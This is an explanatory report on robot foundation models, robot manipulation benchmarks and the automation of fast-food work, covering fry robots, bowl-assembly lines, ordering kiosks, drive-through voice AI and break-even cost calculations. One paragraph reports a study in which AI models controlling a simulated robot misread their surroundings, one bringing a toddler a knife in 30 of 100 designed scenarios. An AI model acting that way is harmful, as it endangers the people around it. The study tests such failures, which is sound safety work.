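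Figure was paying people to film themselves, and by September they were uploading about 55 minutes of video every second. At that rate the company would collect a million hours in less than two weeks. Dyna Robotics (2026), which makes towel-folding robots, announced in August that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video, or about 170 years of waking life. Dyna also reported a scaling law, meaning the model improved predictably as the data grew. If such laws hold for success in real kitchens, a company can estimate how much video it needs to buy.

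### How a robot foundation model learns

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on varied data and then adapted to particular tasks. One common type, the vision-language-action model, starts as a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can recognise a spatula and understand an instruction to turn the burgers. Developers then train it on robot recordings. The model predicts the next movements from the camera images, the instruction and the arm's current position, and training adjusts it to bring its predictions closer to what the recorded robot did.

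Other companies use different starting points. As Rivière and Denain explain, 1X begins with a model that generates video and works out the actions that would produce the scenes it predicts. Skild AI trains on a huge number of simulations of robots of many shapes, and Generalist AI uses a large collection of real robot recordings. All three expect a robot with broad prior training to do better at a new task than one trained from scratch. The Toyota Research Institute tested this idea in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, and found that a pretrained model matched or beat programs trained for a single task on nearly all of the tasks.

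The developers still have to adapt the model to get good results on hard tasks. Somebody records demonstrations where the robot will work, and the developers train the model further on them. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened this process to outside companies through an online service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A customer uploads recordings, adapts one of Physical Intelligence's models and runs it over the internet. Early users included two food-robot companies, CloudChef and Chef Robotics. Another early user, Almond, spent four days improving a model that smooths the edges of parts for its own robots.

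Physical Intelligence found that its partners solved very different problems in much the same way. The problems included an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop and a factory part that landed in the wrong position. Each partner collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next. The company's announcement describes how the models are used more than how often they succeed, so it is better evidence that companies can adapt the models themselves than that the resulting robots are reliable. The need to repeat this process also suggests that a robot adapted to one restaurant might need more work before it could move to another.

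The number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a task may be falling quickly. According to DoNews, NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model averaged 95 percent success after only five demonstrations of each task. If that holds in ordinary kitchens, a shift manager could teach a robot to make a new sandwich in a few minutes. But 95 percent success on a short task is well below the reliability that a 20-step sequence requires.

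### Epoch AI's assessment in February 2026

Rivière and Denain rated robots on particular tasks using a five-level scale. At the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of a task. Robots with "significant limits in lab" have individual skills but are not close to useful in the real world. Robots "validated in lab" have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable under controlled conditions, so a company could consider using them. A pilot deployment is real use in a limited area or for limited purposes, and a production deployment is commercial use with proven economic value. The survey counted only robots that acted without human control, which excluded most industrial robots because they follow a fixed script.

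| Task and level | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking: production deployment | Over 99% | Close to human per item | Thousands of object types, in a workplace designed around the robot |
| Folding laundry: validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | About five times slower than a person on towels | One model folded 50 new items in a new home |
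| Cleaning a kitchen: significant limits in lab | No robot did the whole job | About 40% slower than a person at handling dishes, in the best demonstration | Some work in unfamiliar homes, but little testing with different dishes or food residue |
| Cooking simple meals: early research stage | Unclear for most systems | About 60% of human speed on a griddle | No robot learned new recipes from a few demonstrations |

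The warehouse robots succeed partly because their weaknesses matter less in this job. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks goods from shelves and stows them, works in an area without people and alerts a person to help with the rare item it cannot handle. It only has to move items from one place to another. It must grip a packet of crisps more gently than a book, but it doesn't have to open the packet and portion out the contents.

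How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on the item. Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, with a 99.4 percent success rate and no human help, and its commercial robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten customers in three months. Napkins and towels are all much alike. Jeans are harder, and Physical Intelligence's robot took at least ten times as long as a person to fold a pair. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reported on a newer arrangement, in which a Physical Intelligence model controlled another company's robot at a commercial laundry. The robot ran without human help 92 percent of the time, but somebody still had to be available for the other 8 percent.

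The low rating for cooking is less relevant to a burger restaurant than it seems. Rivière and Denain asked for a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the chopping, and expected the robot to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A fast-food cook makes the same few items from ingredients that arrive already prepared. One system, Zippy, was already doing work close to burger flipping. It cooked meat on a flat griddle for professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, after people had peeled and cut the ingredients. Cleaning up afterwards is closer to the kitchen-cleaning task, in which robots loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces but no single robot did the whole job.

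Rivière and Denain did not consider speed the main obstacle to using robots. They estimated that most robots are three to ten times slower than people, but noted that a robot working 20 hours a day can make up for it. Longer hours help with laundry, which can wait until morning, but a robot that takes four times as long to make a burger cannot catch up on lunch orders by working overnight.

They saw transfer as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations used a robot trained for one task in one place, and few companies tested what happened when the objects or surroundings changed. A household robot that needs retraining whenever its owner buys a new pan would be of little use. A restaurant chain has an easier problem, since it can buy the same pans for every branch.

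Robots that move around without handling much were well ahead of those that handle objects. By February 2026, they were delivering food in several cities, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting underwater structures. Mining companies were running thousands of self-driving trucks. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors rarely matter in navigation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces to manage, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably. For sewer work, this suggests that machines will become good at travelling through pipes and filming cracks before they can repair them well.

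### RoboDojo: from July to December 2026

RoboDojo allows a more direct comparison between robots and people. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, such as stacking bowls, hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger. For the real tests, Chen and colleagues fixed the lights, cameras and starting positions so that every program faced the same conditions. Each program attempted each task ten times. Three people scored the recordings without knowing which program they were watching.

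In July 2026, the best of ten programs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed 12.8 percent of the attempts. It was an older model that the RoboDojo team had adapted using its demonstrations. Experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely completed 100 percent, so the arms and grippers were good enough for every task and the shortfall was in the software.

Three of the real tasks involved food. In the first, the robot had to lay a steak and a knife on a cutting board, put vegetables and shrimp in a pot, place the pot on a stove and cover it. This required no cutting or cooking, but π0.5 succeeded only once in ten attempts and the other nine programs never did. In the second, the robot had to put several fruits into one bowl and pour them into a larger one. π0.5 succeeded twice in ten attempts, and no other program did. The third task was to put two slices of bread in a toaster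 and two bowls on a plate, and no program completed it. Programs often completed part of a task, however. Across all the real tasks, π0.5 had a full success rate of 12.8 percent, but it scored 22.9 points out of 100 when the evaluators gave credit for partial progress.

In the simulated tests, the programs showed the weakness in transfer that Rivière and Denain had described. On the tasks designed to test this, the testers changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects. A person would barely notice most of these changes, but the score of the program with the best overall results fell from 22.0 to 1.6, and nearly every other program also lost most of its score.

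Scores in simulation then rose quickly. In July the best program completed 8.8 percent of the simulated tasks, while expert operators using virtual-reality equipment completed 76 percent. By November, DoNews reported 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2, up from 27.6 percent for its predecessor. *LEAP* (2026), a system that carries out a movement plan only after the proof checker Lean certifies it, reached 73.8 percent. LEAP ran ten attempts per task instead of the usual 50, but the margin is far too large for that to explain.

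Much of this progress came from language models not designed mainly for robots. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) describes how the RoboDojo team tested three of them as controllers with no trained robot program underneath. Such a model uses images to decide what to do, then issues commands or writes code to move the arm. As recently as July, Anthropic found that specialised vision-language-action models were far better at handling objects than language models in direct control. In October, all four language models in the RoboColiseum test still did worse than a specialised program at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, although they were better at following instructions and understanding space.

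By late November, language models held the top two places in an index that combines results from many robot tests. Playground, the company that runs the index, had tracked five of those tests since January 2025 (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). The share of tasks that the best program completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground also found that the newest top-ranked models were much better with robots than their coding ability would predict. It suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robot use.

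Success on real robot arms was still much rarer than in simulation. Playground reported that the top language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's newer real-robot test. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. Playground calculated that if progress since September continued for a year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of these tasks, in roughly three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The higher estimate projects a year of progress from only three months.

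Robots can avoid waiting for a large language model during a task if the model writes the control program beforehand. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a project in which the model developed programs for eight tasks. The programs then ran on a two-armed robot without further help from the model and succeeded 92 percent of the time. This approach should suit a restaurant that performs the same tasks all day, but it may be less useful when something unexpected happens, because the model isn't there to revise the plan.

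Tests based on actual jobs have been less encouraging. Robots' Last Exam, released in late November, began with ten real work settings, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. Both Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored zero for handling objects, according to the headline of 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). A model can therefore come close to human operators on RoboDojo's simulated tasks and still be unable to make coffee in a shop.

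Misunderstanding the surroundings can also make a robot dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, both in writing and while controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand what was around them. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this figure is not an accident rate, but it shows why a restaurant could not rely on a model's sensible written answers about kitchen safety.

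### The Tau Robotics burger

On 16 November 2026, Alexander Koch, the founder of Tau Robotics, posted a video of one of the company's humanoid robots making him a burger. Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, describes the robot unpacking bags, preparing the ingredients, cooking, assembling the burger with cheese and lettuce, and tidying up. The video is a single take, played at four times normal speed. Koch said that a remote human operator guides the robot's control systems at different levels.

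In February, Rivière and Denain had found robots doing only parts of the cooking, such as grilling meat that somebody else had prepared. In the video, Tau's robot goes through the whole sequence at least once, including the cleaning, which a machine built only to cook patties would leave to the staff. Its arms and hands can evidently manage every step with human guidance.

How much the software contributed is harder to judge. Guidance at different levels could mean anything from telling the robot to start on the cheese to steering its hand. The difference matters because human operators in the RoboDojo tests completed every real task, while the best software, using the same arms, succeeded only about one time in eight. A robot that works well under remote control might do very little by itself. Tau could still sell its services that way, but a person would then be doing some of the cook's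 work remotely.

Viewers can also learn almost nothing about a robot's reliability from a single success. A robot that gets only one burger in 20 right has a 64 percent chance of making at least one good burger in 20 attempts, and viewers cannot know how many attempts came before the one Koch posted. NVIDIA calculates that measuring a success rate of around 90 percent to within two percentage points takes about 1,030 trials. To be 95 percent confident that a robot gets at least 99 burgers in 100 right, a restaurant would have to watch it make about 300 in a row without a failure. The test would have to take place in the restaurant's own kitchen, at normal speed and with nobody guiding the robot.

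## What has been automated in fast-food restaurants

The machines that restaurants have bought so far are much simpler than Tau's humanoid. Some are computers that take orders, and others are kitchen machines that do one job, such as frying chips or filling salad bowls. The order-taking computers have spread much further. In October 2026, more than 890 Taco Bell drive-throughs had software that took orders by voice, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). Flippy, the best-known kitchen robot, had 14 units in restaurants at the end of 2025, according to its maker's last published count.

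### The work of a fast-food cook, task by task

O*NET OnLine, the public website of the US occupational database, lists 19 tasks for fast-food cooks. Besides cooking, they include taking payment, checking food quality and restocking display cases. The entry describes the job as preparing a few basic items, normally with "large-volume single-purpose cooking equipment".

Fast-food cooks worked with machines long before anybody tried robots. Many McDonald's grills have a hot upper plate that closes on the patties and cooks both sides at once, and at Burger King a conveyor carries the patties through a broiler. With either machine, nobody has to flip a burger. Somebody still has to load the patties and put the cooked ones into buns, so automating the flipping did not eliminate the cook's job.

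The table covers the main tasks in a burger restaurant and the machines that existed for them in late 2026.

| Task | Machine or software | How widely restaurants use it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | Touchscreen kiosks, phone apps, voice systems at the drive-through | Kiosks and apps are common at large chains; voice systems are in hundreds of restaurants |
| Taking payment | Kiosks and apps | Common, though many customers still pay a person |
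| Grilling | Two-sided grills, conveyor broilers, robot arms | Grills and broilers are standard at some large chains; robot arms are rare |
| Frying | Flippy | 14 units at the end of 2025 |
| Assembling meals | Bowl-filling lines, burger machines | Over 20 Sweetgreen restaurants and one Wonder restaurant have bowl lines; people still assemble most burgers |
| Packing | Software that checks the bag | McDonald's plans to introduce it from 2027; people do the packing |
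| Restocking | Software that tracks stock | People carry and unpack the goods |
| Cleaning | No robot in general use | People do it |
| Handling complaints | No machine in general use | People do it |

Several of these tasks require both information and physical handling. To restock the lids, for example, an employee has to notice that they are running out and fetch a box. ArchIQ, a system that McDonald's plans to start installing in its US restaurants in 2027, will track the stock and check each bag before it leaves the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). An employee will still have to fetch the box and fill the bag.

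O*NET's task list for the occupation does not include handling complaints, but 45 percent of respondents to its survey said they dealt with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day.

### Flippy's move from the grill to the fryer

Miso Robotics, a California company founded in 2016, originally built its robot Flippy to turn burgers. CaliBurger, a small chain, began using Flippy at a grill in Pasadena in March 2018 but withdrew it within days because the staff needed more practice working with its timing.

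Miso soon switched to fried food. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Miso Robotics (2026) explained that even the busiest restaurants may cook only a modest number of burgers a day, whereas many restaurants serve chips with almost everything. A frying robot is therefore in use for more of the day, and in more restaurants.

Frying also requires less dexterity than flipping burgers, because the robot only has to move a rigid basket, whatever is inside it, rather than get a spatula under something soft and greasy. Flippy's software uses camera images to identify the food in its input bins, then sets the cooking time and order. The arm hangs from an overhead rail and works inside an enclosed station. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet your new robot fry cooks*, reports that a frying version went to two baseball stadiums about two years after Miso unveiled the original, and that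 the third generation can fry and portion more than 40 menu items.

Miso's filing also shows what became of its agreements with restaurants.

| Customer | Agreement began | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CaliBurger, Shoreline | August 2021 | Robot removed December 2024 |
| CaliBurger, Westlake | November 2021 | Robot removed December 2024 |
| White Castle | February 2022 | Continuing |
| CaliExpress, a showcase restaurant run with CaliBurger | November 2023 | Robot removed September 2024 |
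| Insert Coin | June 2025 | Continuing |
| DHUDC | August 2025 | Continuing |
| Nio's | November 2025 | Continuing |

Jack in the Box, a large burger chain, never got past the trial stage. It had one Flippy, which Miso removed in November 2025 after the two companies agreed to end the pilot.

In October 2023 White Castle, Miso Robotics' biggest customer, announced that it intended to put a Flippy robot in nearly a third of its roughly 350 restaurants, which would have meant more than 100 robots. At the start of that month, Miso had 17 units on lease to White Castle, Jack in the Box and other partners. By the end of 2025 the fleet had shrunk to 14, at White Castle and Insert Coin combined.

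Miso says it was busy designing the third generation and no longer wanted pilots that dragged on for two years. It says the new Flippy is half the size of the old one, twice as fast, 70 percent quicker to install and far more reliable. These are a manufacturer's claims, but in making them Miso is also fairly frank about what was wrong with the earlier versions.

Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2026) reports revenue of $514,798 for 2025, a third more than the year before. Miso spent $1.43 million providing the goods and services it sold, so it lost money on them even before paying for research and marketing. Its total loss was $19.5 million.

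There are signs that the fleet has grown since then, though Miso has made it hard to tell by how much. In March 2026 it announced that Flippy had cooked five million baskets and was in seven states. According to Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics' Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026), the announcement named Jack in the Box among the chains where Miso had deployed the robot, though the chain's only unit had gone four months earlier. In June the company declined to say how many Flippys were operating. By November one was operating the fryers at Zesty Eatz, a restaurant in Great Falls, Montana, according to *Automation moves into the kitchen at Zesty Eatz in Great Falls* (Shores, 2026). O*NET counts about 669,500 fast-food cooks in the United States, so even a fleet ten times its 2025 size would be tiny by comparison.

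Rich Hull, Miso's chief executive, says the robot can handle 90 percent of the labour at the fry station. Even if he is right, most of the tasks in the first table are done elsewhere in the restaurant.

### Pizza vans, a burger machine and salad bowls

Zume, founded in 2015, had a much bigger plan than Miso. It set out to automate pizza making from the raw dough onward, with the pizzas baking in delivery vans on the way to customers. It raised $375 million from the investment firm SoftBank at a reported valuation of $2.25 billion. QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026) attributes the plan's failure partly to the difficulty of cooking in a moving vehicle. Zume began to focus on licensing its technology in 2018, left the pizza business for compostable packaging in 2020 and shut down in 2023.

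Zume's vans were a bad idea because a moving vehicle is a less controlled place than a kitchen. But they can't fully explain why Zume failed, since Piestro, Basil Street and Picnic also failed, and their pizza machines stayed in one place. Hull, who bought Zume's technology for Miso in June 2026, thinks the robots were fine and the market was not ready for them, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the failure of four companies with different machines suggests that automating pizza-making was easier than doing it profitably.

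In 2018 the company Creator opened a restaurant in San Francisco around a machine that made whole burgers. The machine ground and cooked the beef, sliced the bun and tomatoes, and dropped each ingredient onto the bun as it moved along a track. People loaded the ingredients and served the customers. The machine did far more of a burger cook's work than the robot Flippy ever has, and it came before modern robot foundation models, but Creator never grew into a chain.

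Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan, used an industrial robot arm to help prepare its dishes. It closed within a year, and its owners replaced it with a sandwich shop that relied more on people.

The automated line for assembling bowls has lasted longest. A start-up called Spyce began developing it in 2015, and the salad chain Sweetgreen later bought the company and named the machine the Infinite Kitchen. A turntable spins each bowl while the ingredients the customer ordered drop into it. PYMNTS's *Wonder's Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026) cites reports that the machine was in use in more than 20 Sweetgreen restaurants. As part of an effort to become profitable, Sweetgreen sold the business in December 2025 for $186.4 million to Wonder, which runs several restaurant brands out of shared kitchens. Sweetgreen kept its machines and a supply agreement, so it still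 uses the technology.

Wonder introduced its own version, the Infinite Makeline, at a restaurant in Manhattan in September 2026. It handles 68 ingredients, and Wonder reports that it can fill up to 500 bowls an hour and completes an order in under three minutes on average. A person fills roughly 30 to 45 bowls an hour, so at full speed the machine fills as many as 11 to 17 people would.

That comparison overstates the machine's advantage in two ways. It counts only the filling, and somebody still has to cook the rice and cut the vegetables. It also assumes that customers order 500 bowls an hour, which few restaurants could hope for. Wonder has dealt with the second problem by having six of its brands, including a salad brand and a poke brand, share one machine. That is probably the cleverest part of the plan, because an expensive machine recovers its cost only while it is running.

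In June the trade press reported that Wonder planned 50 to 100 installations for 2027. In September the company spoke of "tens of locations" in the Northeast, the Washington area and Texas, according to Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026). White Castle's experience is a reason not to count these plans as automation until the systems are installed.

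Chipotle, the burrito chain, has tested several machines but has not adopted any of them across its restaurants. In 2022 it tested a Miso robot that fried tortilla chips, and Miso's filing now lists chip frying among its past experiments. In 2024 Chipotle began restaurant tests of two more machines. One cuts and cores avocados for guacamole, leaving the mashing and seasoning to the staff, and the other fills bowls and salads. A news item listed beside *First Watch Bets on Data and Discipline* still described both as tests in April 2026.

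### Filling trays in food factories

Robots have had more success with similar work in factories. Chef Robotics, based in San Francisco, rents out AI-guided arms that put portions of food into trays on production lines. The company says its arms have handled more than 120 million servings, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026). Café Spice, one of its customers, doubled or tripled the output of each line and cut the excess food in its trays by 67 percent. Amy's Kitchen, which makes frozen meals, reported that its labour productivity rose 17 percent.

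If each hour of labour produces 17 percent more with the arms, the factory needs about 15 percent fewer hours to make the same number of meals, so most of the labour on those lines remained.

These robots suit factories better than restaurants. A factory can make the same meal for hours, with a conveyor bringing every tray to the same spot, while a restaurant switches between items from one customer to the next. Until recently, though, robots were uneconomic even in factories that made many different meals, because each recipe had its own mix of ingredients. Chef's progress is the best evidence in the food business that learned manipulation has begun to be worth using outside the laboratory.

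Factory automation can also reduce the work left for restaurants. *University swaps vending for robotic hot-meal kiosk, sales jump tenfold* (Cansler, 2026) describes a kiosk that stores frozen meals supplied by restaurants. When a customer orders, two robot arms move a meal from the freezer to one of three industrial microwaves, and the meal is ready in five to seven minutes. The kiosk needs no cook on site because people have already cooked the meals elsewhere.

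### How the machines get by without dexterity

None of the restaurant machines that have lasted can handle an arbitrary object in an arbitrary place. They never need to, because their designers have limited the menu, the containers and the layout. This is an example of Simon's point about control over the environment.

With a limited menu, engineers can test in advance every food the machine will serve. Wonder's customers can choose from a huge number of combinations, but all are made from the same set of 68 ingredients, which come out of dispensers built to handle a range of foods. If a recipe is too complicated for one trip down the line, the bowl goes round again.

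A robot that moves containers doesn't have to grip the food. Flippy moves baskets, the university kiosk moves packaged meals, and Wonder's line moves bowls. Precise placement also matters less in a bowl than in a burger, where a patty two centimetres off centre hangs out of the bun. A burger also has to be stacked in order and wrapped without falling apart. These differences probably explain why bowl lines have outlasted burger machines, although burgers are a far bigger business.

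A fixed layout removes most of a robot's need to search for things. A rail keeps Flippy's arm in a known position over the fryers, and a turntable puts each bowl under the right dispenser. But the equipment takes up room in cramped kitchens, and one machine in the wrong place can slow down everyone who has to walk around it. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that restaurants will benefit fully only if they redesign the whole system around the robot. A chain can plan for the equipment much more easily in a new building than in hundreds of old ones.

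The tasks left to people are mostly those between one machine's work and the next, or those involving things that aren't held in a fixed container. Workers cut the ingredients, refill the dispensers and clear up food that lands in the wrong place. Cleaning is particularly hard to automate because grease can be anywhere and the whole surface has to be clean. Wonder's employees add the final touches to each order, and in September the company was still exploring how to automate more of the sauces.

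### Kiosks and staffing

Taking orders is the restaurant task most like office work, because the employee listens, chooses items on a screen and reads the order back without handling food. Chains began automating it with technology that had little to do with AI.

Touchscreen kiosks shift the cashier's part of an order to the customer, who selects a burger, removes the onions and pays by card. The kiosk then sends the order to the kitchen. Because kiosks need neither speech recognition nor dexterity, they were easy to introduce on a large scale. In June 2018 McDonald's said it would add them to about 1,000 US restaurants every quarter for the next two years or so.

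Many people expected ordering kiosks to eliminate cashiers. McDonald's said in 2017 that the kiosks were not a replacement for labour, and that it would move employees into roles such as table service and helping customers. Steve Easterbrook, then its chief executive, gave a commercial reason for the kiosks in 2018, saying that customers who spend longer looking at the menu tend to choose more. Larger orders mean more food to cook and pack, so some of the time saved at the counter is spent in the kitchen.

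A company would say this whether or not it intended to cut staff, and it does not show how many cashiers McDonald's would have hired without kiosks. A restaurant with the same number of employees may be serving more customers with fewer hours of work per order. But kiosks have not visibly emptied restaurants of staff. According to National Restaurant Association figures cited by Rogelberg, employment in quick-service and fast-casual restaurants was about 2 percent above its pre-pandemic level.

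Kiosks are also little help at the drive-through, where customers order from their cars. To automate that, a chain needs software that can listen.

### Voice ordering at the drive-through

A drive-through voice system has to pick out the customer's words from engine noise and passengers' conversation, match them to items on that restaurant's menu, and keep track of changes such as "make one of those a large". It also has to account for items that have sold out. It then reads the order back and sends it to the kitchen, or passes the customer to an employee if it cannot complete the order. It must work quickly because customers dislike waiting for a reply.

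McDonald's tested voice AI for drive-thru orders with IBM in more than 100 US restaurants and ended the trial in 2024, after videos of botched orders had spread online. Shortly afterward, Fox Business' *Taco Bell to expand AI tech at drive-thrus* reported that about 100 Taco Bells in 13 states were using voice AI and that more would follow.

In March 2025 Taco Bell's parent company, Yum, joined with the chipmaker Nvidia to build a voice system, which then went into about 500 restaurants. By August Yum had to slow the expansion and reconsider it, Restaurant Dive reports. Customers were complaining, and some were deliberately placing absurd orders, including one for 18,000 cups of water. The software recognized the words correctly but lacked the common sense to ignore the order, which a teenage worker would have known was a joke.

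Taco Bell kept using voice ordering, and in 2026 it extended its partnership with another supplier, Omilia, whose system had reached more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, somewhat more than a tenth of the chain's US restaurants. Wendy's, Dairy Queen and Zaxbys have also introduced voice ordering. By early December 2026, Checkers & Rally's, a smaller burger chain, had processed more than 11 million orders this way that year, and it planned to have the system in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027.

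The most useful figure on how well AI takes orders comes from mystery shoppers whom the trade magazine QSR sent to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the AI completed 40 percent of the orders it took without help from an employee, double the rate of the year before. The chains tend to publish more flattering measures. According to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, Taco Bell's data show that orders with voice AI take about as long as ordinary ones, and sometimes less.

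McDonald's has returned with a new voice system, Archy, which is part of ArchIQ and speaks English and Spanish. The company says Archy is more than 90 percent accurate, which could refer to whole orders or single items. At 90 percent accuracy for whole orders, one order in ten would contain a mistake. If the figure refers to single items, errors compound as in the burger-patty example, and an order of five items would be entirely right only about 59 percent of the time. Neither reading can be compared directly with the mystery shoppers' 40 percent, because an employee may take over an order before the AI has made a mistake.

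Mistakes also create work. *Chick-fil-A is keeping humans at the drive-thru* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurants, phoned a pizzeria to order one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. The AI assistant insisted he wanted two. He had no easy way to reach a person, so he eventually went to the restaurant, where employees explained that the system had a bug. An employee could have taken the order by phone in about a minute.

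Chick-fil-A has decided to keep people at its drive-throughs, where employees often walk along the line of cars with tablets, taking orders and directing traffic. Andrew Cathy, the chief executive, has ruled out replacing the conversation with customers because he considers it part of what the chain sells, so better speech recognition would not change the decision. He is open to using AI behind the scenes.

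Voice ordering does not seem to have reduced what Taco Bell spends on staff so far. Dane Mathews, its chief digital and technology officer, told Restaurant Business that the company was not seeing lower labour costs, although many restaurant operators hope AI will let them run with fewer workers. His statement is more believable because he had an incentive to advertise savings to the franchisees who decide whether to buy the system. It is also consistent with the 40 percent figure. If an employee has to step in on most orders, the restaurant must keep someone on shift within reach of the headset.

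Taco Bell reports that employees stay longer at restaurants with voice AI. This could be because the system relieves them of an unpleasant job, taking orders over a headset during the dinner rush. It could also be because better-run restaurants adopted the system first, which the company's comparison does not rule out.

McDonald's expects a larger effect, with Archy freeing at least 50 hours of labour a week in each restaurant. That is about seven hours a day, or close to one person's shift. McDonald's says employees will use the time to serve customers, but a franchisee could also schedule one fewer person.

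## When a machine costs less than the worker

McDonald's expects its voice system to free 50 hours of work a week. That would save $52,000 a year for a franchisee who pays $20 an hour, provided the franchisee schedules fewer hours. Whether the system is worth buying depends on how its cost compares with that saving. The same comparison applies to any machine, and it explains much of why restaurants bought so many kiosks and so few robots.

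### The break-even condition

A machine saves its owner money if the labour cost it removes in a year is more than the cost of owning the machine for a year:

w × H > M + K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

Here w is the cost of an hour of labour, and H is the number of paid hours the machine removes each year. M is yearly maintenance, K is the price of the machine with installation, r is the yearly interest rate, and L is the number of years the machine lasts. The last term is the capital charge, the equal yearly payment that would pay off a loan of K with interest over L years.

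Suppose a hypothetical machine costs $50,000, lasts five years and needs $6,000 of upkeep a year. With interest at 10 percent, the purchase price works out to about $13,190 a year, which brings the total to $19,190 a year. If workers are paid $20 an hour, the machine has to replace about 960 paid hours a year, or 18 a week, to break even. At $10 an hour, it has to replace about 1,920 hours a year, which is close to a full-time job.

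The labour cost w is higher than the wage because it includes payroll taxes, benefits and the cost of replacing people who leave. Rogelberg (2026), in *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*, cites a Cornell figure of $5,864 for replacing a fast-food worker. If a worker works 1,500 hours before quitting, that adds nearly $4 to the hourly labour cost.

### What Flippy has to save

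Miso rents out Flippy, its frying robot, for $5,400 a month with no upfront cost, according to The Robot Report. The fee also covers software, support and service, so the annual total of $64,800 replaces the whole right-hand side of the formula. If labor costs $20 an hour, Flippy has to save 3,240 hours of work a year to break even, or about nine hours every day.

Restaurant Dive calculated that a restaurant using Flippy for 12 hours a day pays $14.51 an hour for it, slightly more than the median fast-food cook's wage of $14.31. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25, the robot would have to replace about 8,940 hours of paid work a year to cover its cost. A year has only 8,760 hours, so it would have to replace more than one person working around the clock.

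Miso says Flippy can process about 100 baskets an hour, more than a person generally does. The extra capacity helps only where customers order enough fried food to keep more than one person busy. According to promotional text in Entrepreneur's *This Startup Built the Future of Fast Food*, the robot cuts labour time at the fry station by up to 89 percent. Even if that is right, a restaurant paying $20 an hour would need to have been using at least ten hours of frying labour a day for the savings to cover the robot's cost.

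The rent has not come down as the robot has improved. Fortune (2022) reported a price of $3,500 a month after a $5,000 installation. The current rent may still be too low to sustain the business, since Miso spent nearly three times its 2025 revenue on providing what it sold.

An ordering kiosk has to save much less labor to pay for itself. Owen, Ripley-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Eat Big Macs®, Crunchwraps®, and Whoppers®*, an interview study from the University of California, Santa Cruz, put the price at upwards of $5,000 each. Over five years at 10 percent interest, a $5,000 kiosk costs about $1,320 a year before upkeep. To cover that, it has to save 66 hours of work a year at $20 an hour, or about 11 minutes a day. A kiosk can be this cheap because customers enter their own orders.

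The table compares these machines with an invented software subscription at $200 a month. The $60 column stands for a well-paid office worker.

| Machine or program | Yearly cost | Hours to remove at $10 | At $20 | At $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented $50,000 machine | $19,190 | 1,919 | 960 | 320 |
| Flippy | $64,800 | 6,480 | 3,240 | 1,080 |
| $5,000 kiosk, before upkeep | $1,320 | 132 | 66 | 22 |
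| Invented software subscription | $2,400 | 240 | 120 | 40 |

### Why half the tasks may save no shift

H includes only the hours the owner stops paying for, so it can be zero even for a machine that works all day. Suppose a cook spends half of an eight-hour shift frying, a minute or two at a time, and the rest assembling, packing and cleaning. A robot that takes over the frying frees four hours a day, but in gaps too short to send the cook home, so the owner still pays for eight hours. If the robot is the $50,000 machine above, the owner loses $19,190 a year.

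If two such cooks work the same shift, their free time adds up to one cook's full shift. The owner can then schedule one cook instead of two, which cuts 2,920 hours a year and saves $58,400 at $20 an hour. So the same robot can pay for itself in a busy restaurant and lose money in a quiet one. Even in the busy restaurant, the remaining cook has to keep up with both cooks' leftover tasks at lunchtime, when they all come at once.

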